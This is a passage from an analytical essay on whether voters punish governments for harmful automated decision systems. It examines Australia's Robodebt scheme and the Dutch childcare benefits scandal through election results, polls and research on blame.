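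Refunds of wrongly claimed debts also go directly to individuals, so a government that repays them with an apology may win back some support. A study of rainfall and elections in India, which Blattman posted on his blog, is consistent with this. Voters there punished the ruling party for bad weather, but fewer did so when it responded vigorously. A minister who cancels a bad system before launch gets no thanks, because the wrongful debts are never issued. The comparison with hurricanes is limited, because no one thinks the president causes them.

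The same disaster figures suggest that voters can sometimes trace a benefit to the right politician. Voters rewarded the president's party for federal relief but did not reward state governors for it.

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that voters do care about prevention. In large national surveys, most Americans preferred it to relief and supported more spending on it even if that meant higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Many brought it up before the interviewers did. Local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters hear less about prevention than about relief because relief follows an event that is already in the news.

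Both findings can be true, because Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions. If both are, a minister could get some credit for careful testing by publicising it. Publicising software testing is harder than publicising a flood wall, which people can see, and the minister would have to describe a failure that never happened.

### Whether voters punish the right things

Achen and Bartels (2004), in *Blind Retrospection*, raise a different worry, that voters punish governments for things no government could have prevented. They argue this happens after droughts, floods and even shark attacks, as long as someone can tell a persuasive story that holds the government responsible. Their best-known case is a series of shark attacks off New Jersey in the summer of 1916, which they estimate cost President Woodrow Wilson about ten points in beach communities that autumn (quoted on the history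 site Bunk).

Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall re-examined the evidence in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections*. They collected every fatal shark attack in American history and county results for every presidential election from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic effect of the attacks on the vote. The New Jersey result shrank when they corrected errors in the data for one county's towns, and it did not hold in the other beach counties. According to Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?*, the probability of getting such a result by chance was about 1 per cent as first calculated and 32 per cent after correction. Achen and Bartels (2018) replied in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* that their critics had ignored the politics of the period and made statistical mistakes of their own.

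The shark attacks now look like weak evidence that voters punish politicians for bad luck. Healy and Malhotra also found that storm and flood damage had no significant effect on the president's vote, although the estimate was slightly negative. Where voters do punish bad luck, as in India, they are not necessarily foolish, because in Ferejohn's model voters' best strategy is sometimes to punish bad luck.

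The persuasive story is the part of the argument that matters most for government software. If an agency bills thousands of people for debts they don't owe, the government can blame claimants for not reporting their income or a contractor for writing bad code, while the opposition can say the minister ignored warnings. If voters rely on whichever story sounds best, a true account of the harm won't help the opposition much unless it is also simple.

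### Whether the algorithm takes the blame

An official may hope that people will blame the software rather than the official. Ozer and colleagues tested whether they do by having Americans read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian while drunk. In one version the judge decides alone. In the others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both have recommended either probation or prison, and the judge follows or rejects the advice.

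In the first study, with about 2,800 people, respondents blamed the algorithm for bad advice but did not blame the judge any less. On a scale from 0 to 100, they blamed the judge about 9 points more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, and about 6 points more for overruling it. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. The differences were small and did not affect whether people would vote for the judge. In a second study, with about 1,400 people, the differences were no longer significant. Respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on personal judgement blamed the judge more, which suggests that some people see following the software as a failure to do the job.

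*The algorithm let them do it, the algorithm helped them do it* reports the opposite for biased decisions. In scenarios about courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare, people held the decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had contributed, to about the same extent as when a human adviser had. People treated an algorithm much like any other adviser in both projects, but an adviser reduced the blame on the decision-maker only in this one. Perhaps people readily believe that bias came from the advice, but think that weighing the risk of releasing a dangerous driver is the judge's own job.

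Officials may act as if an algorithm shields them from voters' blame, whether or not it does. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, in which a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Its author suggests that judges expect the recommendation to absorb part of the blame if something goes wrong. Wenzelburger's *Blame Avoidance Strategies and the Use of Algorithms in Public Policy* examines the same motive in American criminal justice policy. A minister who wrongly expects voters to blame the software will be less careful before anything goes wrong.

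We can learn little about ministers from these experiments. Respondents read in a few lines what went wrong, who decided and what the algorithm recommended, all of which the woman with the $2,000 debt has to find out for herself. A judge also signs each decision, whereas a minister may have approved a budget two years earlier and never seen a case. The experiments do suggest that people who know these facts will still blame the human in charge, so the main obstacle is getting the facts to voters.

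### A checklist for a particular system

An hour or two with public documents will answer most of these questions.

| Question | Where to look | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person affected check the decision? | A sample decision letter | No calculation, or records from years ago |
| Will they learn that software was involved? | The letter, the agency's website, a public register if one exists | The supplier's contract keeps the method secret |
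| Can they find others? | Tribunal cases, charities, unions, online groups | Only the agency knows how many people are affected |
| Which politician approved it? | Budget speeches, press releases, parliamentary answers | The only name on record is a procurement officer's |
| Who would publicise a failure? | Local and specialist reporters, the opposition's record | No reporter covers the agency, or the opposition built the system |
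| Will the facts come out before the vote? | Dates of audits, court hearings and the next election | Reports are due after polling day |

Publicity can make up for bad answers to the first three questions, because a reporter can find the error, the software and the other victims. It cannot easily make up for the lack of a responsible politician. If nobody who will be on the ballot publicly backed the system, voters may be furious and still have no one in particular to vote against.

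The answers also help to choose d, the share of affected government supporters who would switch. If most of the answers are good, a quarter is a reasonable guess. If the person affected cannot detect the error and nobody is likely to publicise it, d should be close to zero, however many people the system has harmed.

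## What happened at the polls after Robodebt

Robodebt does fairly well on that checklist. Anyone with old payslips could find the error, the press reported it widely, and the minister who had agreed to develop the scheme later became prime minister. Since the scheme became national news, Australia has held three federal elections and a by-election in the seat of a former minister responsible for it. The Coalition, the alliance of the Liberal and National parties that introduced Robodebt, won the first election, lost the next two and held the seat at the by-election. It is hard to find clear evidence in any of these results that voters punished the Coalition for Robodebt.

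### How a proper benefit became a debt

Benefits for unemployed people and students in Australia depend on what they earn each fortnight. The tax office often knows only what an employer paid them over a longer period, such as a tax year. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with the income the person had declared.

Suppose a student receives a benefit from July to December, finishes her course and starts a job in January at A$2,000 a fortnight. By the end of June she has earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The software divides the A$26,000 by 26 and treats her as earning A$1,000 every fortnight, so her correct declarations of zero income from July to December look false.

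The size of her debt depends on the income test. To simplify the real rules, suppose that her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and that she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100. She had no income, so she was entitled to the full A$500, but an imaginary income of A$1,000 would have reduced that to A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, and adds a 10 per cent penalty. It bills her A$6,435, almost all of the A$6,500 she properly received.

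Averaging also halves her pay from January to June, but she claimed nothing in those months, so this does not reduce her debt. Someone who really earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it would have the same annual total and would owe the A$5,850, but averaging cannot distinguish the two cases. It is reliable only for people whose income is steady. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the royal commission that later investigated it, wrote in The Conversation that many people on benefits do not have steady earnings, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

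An official who checked the file could have caught the mistake. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year, looked for an explanation and, if necessary, asked employers for details before raising a debt. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview, describes how the scheme moved this work to the people who received the letters. Recipients had to disprove the discrepancy, sometimes for a job they had left five years earlier, although the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff deliberately left their compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online. People could receive an averaged debt because they logged on and confirmed that the annual income figure was right, or because they had moved house and never saw the letter.

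Nathan Kearney, a musician in Brisbane, received a demand for about A$2,000 in 2016 and another for about A$4,000 a year later. He could not reach anyone in the agency who would correct them, and he moved back in with his parents. In Context's *Australian Robodebt scandal shows the risk of rule by algorithm*, he blamed the people who built the system and allowed its use, not the computer.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Justice Murphy found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that in that time the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from the 433,000 people in the earlier estimate, an average of roughly A$4,100 each, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. By June 2026 the scheme had cost the government more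 than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily (2026).

Many more people received letters from the scheme than had debts. Clarke, Michael and Abbas (2023), in *Robodebt*, put the number at more than a million, or about 6 per cent of the electoral roll. If all of them had reacted as strongly as the people with debts, the government's estimated loss would rise from 0.2 points to about 0.5. People who received a letter but no debt probably had less reason to change their vote, so the true figure should lie between the two.

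### The scheme and the votes, by date

| Date | The scheme and its exposure | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | The scheme begins with pilots and manual reviews | |
| 2 July 2016 | The online system is about to start on a small scale | Coalition wins the federal election |
| September 2016 | The agency launches the online system nationally, and soon sends 20,000 letters a week | |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Newspapers and social media fill with accounts of false debts | |
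| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that averaging cannot prove a debt | |
| 18 May 2019 | The scheme is still running | Coalition wins, with a two-party swing of 1.2 points towards it |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts by averaging alone | |
| May 2020 | The government promises refunds | |
| 21 May 2022 | Labor has promised a royal commission | Labor wins, with a swing of 3.7 points towards it |
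| August 2022 | The new government sets up the commission | |
| 7 July 2023 | The commission reports | |
| 15 July 2023 | | Coalition holds Fadden, with a swing of 2.7 points towards it |
| 3 May 2025 | | Labor wins again, with a swing of 3.1 points towards it |

Some consequences came even later, more than six years after the scheme ended. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), on the six people the royal commission had referred to it, appeared in March 2026. In June, Justice Beach approved a further settlement for the victims in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

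### 2019: a government wins while the scheme runs

Hardly anyone had heard of the scheme by the July 2016 election, so the May 2019 election was the only one at which voters could knowingly have removed a government that was still running it.

Voters had plenty of information about Robodebt's problems. By January 2017 the press had reported that some people first heard of their supposed debts from debt collectors, and had covered a young man's suicide. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister explaining that averaging produced wrong figures. Whiteford also raised the problem in 2017, and told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

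Ministers denied it, insisting that the system had not changed and that they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who did not deserve it. According to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *The other cost of Robodebt*, some media outlets took part in a ministerial "counter narrative" about using advanced technology to crack down on welfare cheats. From April 2017 ministers could also cite a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who had accepted the agency's method. Voters who had not received a debt notice had to choose between these two accounts, and the official one probably sounded reasonable.

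When Australians voted in May 2019, they did not know about the most damaging evidence against Robodebt, which was the legal advice the government had received. A law firm's draft advice in August 2018 was that the government could not lawfully work out benefits by averaging income, and government lawyers gave similar advice in March 2019. The government gave up the method on 19 November 2019, six months after winning the election.

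Pollsters did not treat the scheme as an election issue. In Essential Report's *2019 election issues* (2019), a poll published on 30 April, people rated how much eleven issues mattered to their vote, and welfare debts were not on the list. Healthcare came first, with 40 per cent giving it the highest score, and transport and infrastructure came last. After the election, 2,179 voters answered questions about what had shaped their choice for the Australian Election Study, an academic survey that has followed every federal election since 1987. The most important issues were management of the economy (24 per cent), health (22 per cent) and the environment (21 per cent).

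The political scientists Cameron and McAllister used the same survey to compare two explanations of the result, one based on ideology and policy and the other on performance. The performance explanation was clearly stronger, and voters' views of party competence and of the leaders played a major part. Labor had a historically unpopular leader and had proposed wide-ranging tax changes. If Robodebt hurt the government's reputation for competence, the damage was too small to outweigh its other advantages.

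None of these surveys isolates the effect of Robodebt on the vote. When an issue is missing from a list, people who care about it have to choose something else, so its absence doesn't prove that nobody voted on it. Listing Robodebt separately would hardly have helped, because a sample of 2,179 voters would include about 57 people with Robodebts, of whom about 20 would otherwise have backed the Coalition. On the assumptions of the starting estimate, five of those 20 switched, which is too few to distinguish from chance. A loss of 0.2 points could also easily go unnoticed in a national swing of 1.2 points.

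A better study would compare how the Coalition's vote changed between 2016 and 2019 in places where many people received debt notices and in similar places where few did. Even then, it would be difficult to isolate the effect of the notices, because they went mostly to areas with many benefit claimants, where support for the government may have changed for other reasons.

### 2022: a government loses after the scheme has ended

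By the May 2022 election, voters were in a much better position to punish the government. It had conceded that the debts had no proper legal basis. Scott Morrison, who as social services minister had agreed to develop the scheme in February 2015, was prime minister and seeking another term. Labor gave voters an alternative by promising a royal commission. But the government had also stopped the scheme, refunded the money and settled the class action, and Morrison had apologised in parliament in 2020 for any hurt or harm. Some victims may have been less angry than they would have been in 2019 had they known then that the debts were unlawful.

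The Coalition lost the 2022 election, but voters gave reasons other than Robodebt. In the Australian Election Study's *The 2022 Australian Federal Election*, 32 per cent named the cost of living as their most important issue, 17 per cent the environment, 15 per cent management of the economy and 14 per cent health. The order was somewhat different when the polling firm JWS Research asked people which issue had most influenced their vote, with 26 per cent naming climate change and the environment and 35 per cent mentioning economic concerns. During the campaign, ANU surveyed more than 3,500 people for *High cost of living top priority for most voters* (2022), and almost two-thirds wanted the next government to make reducing the cost of living its top priority. Neither the published summaries nor the researchers' explanations of the result mention Robodebt.

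An article in The Conversation on the 2022 election study attributed the defeat to the economy, the pandemic and Morrison's leadership. About two-thirds of voters thought the economy had worsened over the previous year, and only 30 per cent thought the federal government had handled the pandemic well.

The best argument that Robodebt mattered in 2022 is that it could have contributed to Morrison's unpopularity. A voter who had read about the refunds might have thought him careless or unkind, and then told a survey that she had voted on leadership. This is plausible, but it cannot be checked against these figures, and people also disliked Morrison for other reasons after his nearly four years as prime minister.

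The size of the defeat also limits how much Robodebt could have mattered. The Coalition won 47.9 per cent of the two-party vote, and adding back 2.0 points, the highest of the earlier estimates, would bring it to only 49.9 per cent. A loss of 0.2 points, the starting estimate, might have decided one seat, Gilmore in New South Wales, which Labor won by 373 votes. Without Gilmore, Labor would still have had a bare majority, with 76 of the 151 seats in the House of Representatives.

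### From "cheats" to "victims"

Whether people without a debt notice held the scheme against the government depended partly on how they saw those who had one. Researchers at the University of New South Wales compared 42 news articles about Robodebt from 2016 and 2023. According to Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'*, most of the 2016 reporting portrayed people with debts as "cheats" and "frauds". By 2023 journalists described them as "victims" and "vulnerable", and were much more likely to quote them.

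So at first reporters described the scheme much as ministers did. In January 2015 Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The scheme gave readers who believed the letters went to cheats a reason to vote for the government, just as it gave one to the voters in the earlier estimate who wanted tougher checks on benefits. The royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, said politicians on both sides had used this kind of language for years, so Labor was not ideally placed to argue against it.

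The study is small, and its two years do not include the elections of May 2019 and May 2022, so it cannot show how newspapers described people with debts at those times. Many reports were already sympathetic by the end of 2016, since the royal commission described the media that December as saturated with stories of wrong debts. The change to "victims" may also have come after the change of government. Much of the 2023 coverage appeared during or after the royal commission, which livestreamed its hearings and let people with debts testify in public. Sympathetic reporting produced by those hearings cannot have helped to defeat the Coalition the year before. Any effect it had on voting should have appeared at the next electoral test, eight days after the commission reported.

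### Fadden, 15 July 2023

Stuart Robert held Fadden, a safe seat on Queensland's Gold Coast, for the Liberal National Party (LNP), which represents the Coalition in that state. He had announced the refunds in 2020 as minister for government services (Government News, 2020). He resigned from parliament in 2023, and the commission criticised him in its report. Peter Dutton, the opposition leader, suggested that the government had timed the report for the by-election, but the reporting date had been set a week before Robert resigned (The New Daily, 2023).

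Labor highlighted Robert, the criticised minister, in its campaign, but his party's new candidate, Cameron Caldwell, won 63.35 per cent of the two-party vote in the official count (Australian Electoral Commission, *2023 Fadden By-election*, 2023). This was 2.72 points more than the LNP's 60.63 per cent in 2022.

Opposition parties normally gain at by-elections, so the LNP's swing in Fadden has to be compared with the usual one. The closest comparison is with by-elections where the opposition was defending its own seat, as the LNP was. The election analyst Kevin Bonham (2023), in *Fadden Live*, found the LNP's swing slightly better than the average for those contests, which leaves no gap for Robodebt to explain. The average swing against a government in all by-elections where both main parties stand is higher, at about 3.6 points, according to The Conversation's report on the night. The LNP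 fell 0.9 points short of that, or about 800 votes out of 88,748, which might look like a Robodebt penalty. Bonham rejected this comparison because oppositions gain less on average when they are defending their own seats.

Labor never expected to win a seat that the LNP held by 10.6 points, but a protest could still show up in a safe seat, which has many LNP supporters who could change sides. Because the by-election could not change the government, an LNP voter who was angry about Robodebt could vote against the party without giving up its other policies. That makes a by-election a little like a vote on a single issue. However, turnout was only 72.5 per cent, compared with 86.5 per cent in 2022, and nobody knows how those who stayed at home would have voted.

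Robert's absence from the ballot is a stronger reason not to read the result as forgiveness. Voters who blamed him personally could no longer vote against him. According to Bonham, he had attracted few personal votes, so the LNP may have gained simply by replacing him with Caldwell, a well-known local councillor. If some LNP supporters had deserted Robert in 2022 and came back for Caldwell, the swing to the party would even be a sign that they had punished Robert. An unusually high 77 per cent of preferences from One Nation, a right-wing populist party, went to the LNP. Bonham suggests this could reflect relief at Robert's departure, satisfaction with Dutton's leadership or annoyance with the Labor government.

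The United Australia Party and the Liberal Democrats, which together won 9.5 per cent of first preferences in 2022, did not stand in 2023. Their absence can explain much of the 4.5-point rise in the LNP's first-preference vote, but it adds to the 2.72-point two-party swing only if people ranked the two main parties differently the second time. The two-party figure for 2022 already included the preferences of those two parties' voters, so someone who had put the United Australia Party first and the LNP ahead of Labor counted for the LNP at both votes.

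The commission's report also had little time to influence voters. About 55 per cent of the formal votes were cast at early-voting centres or by post, some of them probably before the report's release on 7 July. The LNP had campaigned on crime in Queensland, and Dutton attributed the win to the cost of living.

Bonham advised against attributing the result to any one issue, and he was right, because by-elections vary so much. In April, for example, the government had taken the Melbourne seat of Aston from the Coalition. The Fadden result is weak evidence that the royal commission did not seriously damage the LNP as a party. It can't show whether voters would have punished Robert himself, because he had already left the seat.

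### What Labor gained without many votes

An opposition can benefit from a scandal that wins it hardly any votes. Promising an inquiry had little downside for Labor, embarrassed a sitting prime minister and pleased supporters who already disliked the scheme. Labor set up the commission in August 2022, three months after taking office, and on the day of its report the ministers Rishworth, Shorten and Dreyfus called the commission "a key election commitment".

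The commission heard 115 witnesses, and the government handed over more than 958,000 documents. A re-elected Coalition would probably not have held such an inquiry. It had dismissed a critical Senate committee report in 2017, as Clarke and colleagues describe, and when Morrison apologised in 2020 he still defended the recovery of welfare debts as a difficult job. The victims' lawyers found grounds for a new claim in the documents, and the settlement that Beach approved in 2026 was worth up to A$548.5 million, on top of A$112 million from the first settlement. People who voted Labor because of the cost of living therefore helped expose Robodebt, though most of them did not have that in mind.

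Electoral accountability would have meant that ministers feared losing votes over the scheme and behaved better. Instead, Australia got a royal commission because a rival party with a reason to investigate won office on other issues. Had the Coalition won in 2022, there would have been no royal commission, even with the same number of angry voters. The Australian Election Study's *Trends in Australian Political Opinion* reports that Labor's first-preference vote was 32.6 per cent, its lowest since the 1930s, so its victory did not reflect widespread enthusiasm for its program either.

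A new government also has more reason to investigate its predecessor than to accept limits on itself. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, which would bind Labor as much as the Coalition. In *Labor leaves Robodebt victims without justice while welfare harms continue* (2025), the Greens complained that Labor had still not carried out key recommendations more than two years after the commission, although it had accepted them all in principle.

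Voters do not seem to have rewarded Labor for the inquiry or punished it for the delay. At the 2025 election it won 94 of 150 seats, 17 more than in 2022. In *The 2025 Australian Federal Election*, Cameron, McAllister and colleagues (2025) asked voters to choose the most important issue from a list of ten, which again did not include welfare debts. The cost of living came first with 36 per cent, followed by health with 13 per cent. Cameron and colleagues attribute the landslide to the party leaders, the parties' policies and the international situation, including American tariffs announced during the campaign, along with longer-term changes such as the growing share of younger voters.

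The automated welfare penalties that the employment department confirmed in October 2026 will therefore return under the party that exposed Robodebt. Australians who object to them can put a smaller party first on their ballot, but in most seats their votes will still end up with Labor or the Coalition.

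## What happened at the polls after the Dutch and British scandals

Australians voted in 2019 while ministers were still defending Robodebt, and again in 2022 after the refunds. Dutch voters had a clearer choice. Their government resigned in January 2021 because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, and they elected a new parliament two months later. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat.

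### What the Dutch tax authority did to parents

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim an allowance that covers much of the cost of registered childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks claims later. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to help decide whom to check. The model learned from past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new application a score between 0 and 1. Not having Dutch nationality or having a low income raised the score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, but got no explanation of the scores.

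If anything was wrong with a claim, however small, the Dutch tax authority could demand the whole childcare allowance back. Suppose a year of childcare costs €15,000 and the allowance covers 90 per cent of it, or €13,500. The mother owes the remaining €1,500 but pays only €1,000, so she can show payments of €14,500. Ninety per cent of that is €13,050, so a proportionate rule would take back €450, but the tax authority would take back the full €13,500. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

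Staff could also label a parent's conduct deliberate or grossly negligent, and then refuse an affordable repayment plan. DW's *Dutch elections* (2021) describes Kristie Rongen, a single mother who had to repay €92,000, including €30,000 in interest, within two years. That is more than €3,800 a month, twice her net income of €1,900. Officials took money from her bank account and tracked her down on the motorway to seize her car.

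The software was only part of the cause. Staff found many of the victims by investigating childcare agencies and treating all of a suspect agency's customers as suspects. The repayment rule came from lawyers and judges, and some families would still have been subjected to it if the model had been unbiased. Under the €450 rule, a biased model would have discriminated but ruined few people.

At the time of the election, the usual estimate was that 20,000 parents had been wrongly accused. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose clients had lost their allowance, was among the first to see a pattern. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and from 2018 reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published a series of disclosures. In parliament the most persistent questioners were Renske Leijten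 of the opposition Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt of the Christian Democrats, a governing party. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

### An election two months after the resignation

The resignation was less drastic than it sounds, because the election was already due in March, the ministers stayed on as caretakers, and Rutte led his party, the liberal-conservative VVD, into the campaign. The VVD went from 33 seats to 34 in the 150-seat lower house. Of its three coalition partners, the progressive liberal D66 gained five seats, the Christian Democrats lost four, and the small ChristenUnie kept its five. The four parties together went from 76 seats to 78.

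Even a party that gains a seat may have lost votes over a scandal, because it might otherwise have gained more. In the March edition of *De TK-verkiezingen van 2021*, the pollsters Kanne and Driessen (2021) tracked the VVD's support before and after the resignation.

| Date | What had just happened | VVD share | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | The committee is about to report | 27.4% | 43 |
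| 11 January 2021 | The committee has reported | 27.5% | 43 |
| 25 January | The cabinet has resigned | 27.1% | 42 |
| 1 February | | 27.3% | 43 |
| 15 February | The campaign has begun | 24.6% | 39 |
| 2 March | Rongen has confronted Rutte in a televised debate | 23.4% | 37 |
| 8 March | | 22.7% | 36 |
| 17 March | Election result | 21.9% | 34 |

The committee's report and the resignation had no visible effect on support for the VVD. It fell 0.4 points between 11 and 25 January, well within the poll's margin of error of nearly two points either way. Kanne and Driessen (2021) wrote in the February edition of *De TK-verkiezingen van 2021* that the affair had never really affected Rutte or his party.

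The VVD then lost more than five points in six weeks. This may have been a penalty for the affair, since some voters may have thought about it only when they had to choose. But satisfaction with the cabinet had been falling since November, from 67 to 55 per cent, and the public was tiring of the lockdown. The VVD's decline also began two weeks before Rongen's debate with Rutte and did not speed up after it. The polls don't show how much each of these causes contributed.

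### Why disapproval did not become votes

The affair met three of the five conditions for punishment at the polls. Voters knew about it. In a poll in the first days of March, reported in *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* (Kanne and Driessen, 2021), 97 per cent had heard of it and 54 per cent said they knew the substance. Voters also knew whom to blame. *De Tweede Kamerverkiezing van 2021* (van der Meer and Lubbers, 2021) analysed the national election study, which questioned a random sample of voters before and after polling day. People held the VVD most responsible, followed by Labour, which had governed with it until 2017, and they singled out Rutte and two other politicians. The election also came while the story was fresh.

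The affair did not meet the two remaining conditions, weight and an alternative. VVD voters did not excuse it. In the early March poll, 54 per cent of them, a larger share than among voters as a whole, called it the worst of three government failures, ahead of the damage from gas extraction in Groningen and the handling of the pandemic. But when asked why they were voting for the VVD, 59 per cent mentioned stable government and 54 per cent Rutte. Economic policy was a priority for 41 per cent of them, and benefits and poverty for 5 per cent. The pollsters' list of issues did not include the affair, but the campaign gives little sign that they left out a major issue. Taxes and the benefits scandal together took up about 9 per cent of campaign coverage, against almost 40 per cent for the pandemic and healthcare. A fuller report on the same election study, *Versplinterde vertegenwoordiging*,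 by Sipma, Lubbers and colleagues, adds that the broken trust between citizens and government hardly came up in the campaign.

Researchers offer several explanations. The first is that the pandemic led people to rally behind the government. The VVD was heading for 27 seats on 13 March 2020 and for 43 two months later. Governing parties nearly always lose ground in Dutch elections, and before the virus arrived this coalition was on course to lose more than a fifth of its seats. According to van der Meer and Lubbers, the 2021 election was the first since 1998 in which a governing coalition did not lose seats overall.

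In February 63 per cent of voters considered Rutte a reliable prime minister, putting him 15 points ahead of his nearest rival. He gave televised briefings on the virus almost every other week. Van Holsteyn and Irwin, two political scientists at Leiden University, point out in *The Liberal Party once again emerges as the largest party* that almost all parties had backed the restrictions. The opposition therefore had little to attack him with on the virus, the subject people cared about.

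The third explanation is that the victims were few and probably not typical VVD voters. Mariken van der Velden, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, told DW that VVD supporters generally do not depend on state benefits. A seat took about 69,500 votes in 2021, so even 40,000 parents voting together could not have taken a seat from any party, and some of them could not vote because they were not Dutch citizens. Any electoral penalty therefore had to come from people who had never received a repayment demand, as Ferejohn's argument about sociotropic voting implies.

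The election study gives a rough upper limit on how many voters the VVD lost over the affair. About 15 per cent of voters said beforehand that the affair and the resignation would influence their vote, and most of them were already voting for parties other than the VVD and Labour. People who had voted VVD in 2017 were the least influenced, and a quarter to a third of those who were influenced voted VVD again. If the full 15 per cent applied to the VVD's 21.3 per cent of the 2017 vote, and three-quarters of those people left, the party would have lost 15% × 21.3% × 75%, or about 2.4 points, worth three or four seats. The real loss must have been smaller, because VVD voters were less affected than average and some of those who left would have done so anyway. Van der Meer and Lubbers call the effect "very limited".

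An election in the middle of a pandemic may be a poor test, since the affair might have lost the governing parties more votes in a calmer year. But calm years may not be common. The pandemic was an unusually big issue, yet in Australia the cost of living and the party leaders were enough to overshadow Robodebt.

### Who offered an alternative

Parties in both government and opposition shared the blame, so angry voters had few alternatives. Lodewijk Asscher, who led the opposition Labour party, had been minister for social affairs from 2012 to 2017. Labour's support fell from 8.9 to 7.1 per cent between mid-December and 11 January, slightly more than chance would normally produce. He resigned on 14 January, and by early February Labour was back at 8.3 per cent. The clearest movement in the polls was therefore a fall in support for an opposition party, and it mostly reversed after he left.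 Asscher accepted responsibility and resigned before voters could judge him, which is close to how the fear of elections is supposed to work.

The Socialists had the best claim to a reward from voters, because Leijten, a member of the party, had helped expose the affair. Kanne and Driessen found in February that voters praised her for this, but her party's support had stayed at 9 to 11 seats for a year. At the election, the party won 9 seats, down from 14.

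Voters did reward Omtzigt, the MP who had exposed the government. Dutch voters choose a candidate on a party's list, and about 342,000 of them chose him, more than a third of all the votes for the Christian Democrats and enough to fill almost five seats. This is the best evidence that the affair moved votes in 2021, but nobody knows how many of those voters would have voted for the party anyway. The choice was also still bundled, because a vote for Omtzigt counted for a party that had sat in the cabinet that resigned.

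### What can be put down to the affair later on

The mood changed within days of the election. On 25 March a photographer captured a coalition negotiator's notes, which included the words "position Omtzigt, appointment elsewhere". Rutte denied having discussed Omtzigt's future, but the official record showed that he had, and parliament formally condemned his conduct. *Burgerperspectieven 2021* (Miltenburg, den Ridder and colleagues, 2021), a quarterly survey by a government research institute, reported a sharp fall in political trust that spring, which people often attributed to the stalled coalition talks and the political aftermath of the benefits affair. By September only four in ten voters were satisfied with the cabinet, as few as before the pandemic, according to I&O Research's *Vertrouwen in kabinet én overheid én Kaag afgenomen* (2021).

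Trust continued to fall for years. According to Nationaal Kiezersonderzoek's *Kernbevindingen rapport 'Veelstemmig'* (2026), trust in the lower house was 50 per cent in 2021, 30 per cent in 2023 and 19 per cent at the 2025 election. There are two problems with attributing the 2025 figure to the affair.

The election study's 50 per cent is a misleading starting point because it includes some of the goodwill of the pandemic. The study recorded it two months after the cabinet had resigned over the affair. In Statistics Netherlands' series, reported in NL Times' *Confidence in Dutch parliament fell sharply during second Covid year* (2022), trust in parliament was 41 per cent from 2017 to 2019, rose to 53 per cent in 2020 and returned to 42 per cent in 2021. It fell clearly below its pre-pandemic level only later, to 25 per cent at the end of 2022, according to the office's *Trust in Parliament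 at 10-year low*. It was again 25 per cent in 2025, according to *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012*, also from the office. Measured from before the pandemic, that is a fall of 16 points rather than 31.

The affair was also only one of several reasons for low trust since 2021. In *Vertrouwen in de politiek*, a briefing for parliament, Van der Meer and den Ridder (2025) name three causes. Major scandals, including this one and the Groningen gas damage, weakened the belief that government treats people impartially. Successive governments failed to deliver on housing, nitrogen pollution and migration. And from April 2021, political debate was largely about quarrels between politicians. Van der Meer and den Ridder do not say how much each cause contributed, and the quarrels began with the notes about Omtzigt, so the affair probably had some indirect effect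 too.

Rutte formed another cabinet with the same three partners. It fell in July 2023 over asylum policy, and in that November's election the four governing parties went from 78 seats to 41. The loss could be delayed punishment for the affair, but Rutte was no longer standing, and voters had nearly three more years of government to judge. Geert Wilders's far-right PVV came first, after a campaign in which migration was prominent. Hardly any voters can have switched to it to protect parents with a migration background from a discriminatory model.

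Omtzigt's party is the more direct legacy of the affair. He left the Christian Democrats and in August 2023 founded New Social Contract, promising more accountable government and a decent basic standard of living. Three months later it won 20 seats. In their analysis of the 2025 election, the political scientists Otjes and de Jonge trace his national prominence to the affair, and it is fair to say that the party would not have existed without it. But the 20 seats should not be counted as votes about the affair, because the party's programme went well beyond it and Omtzigt appealed to voters who were tired of the established parties for many reasons.

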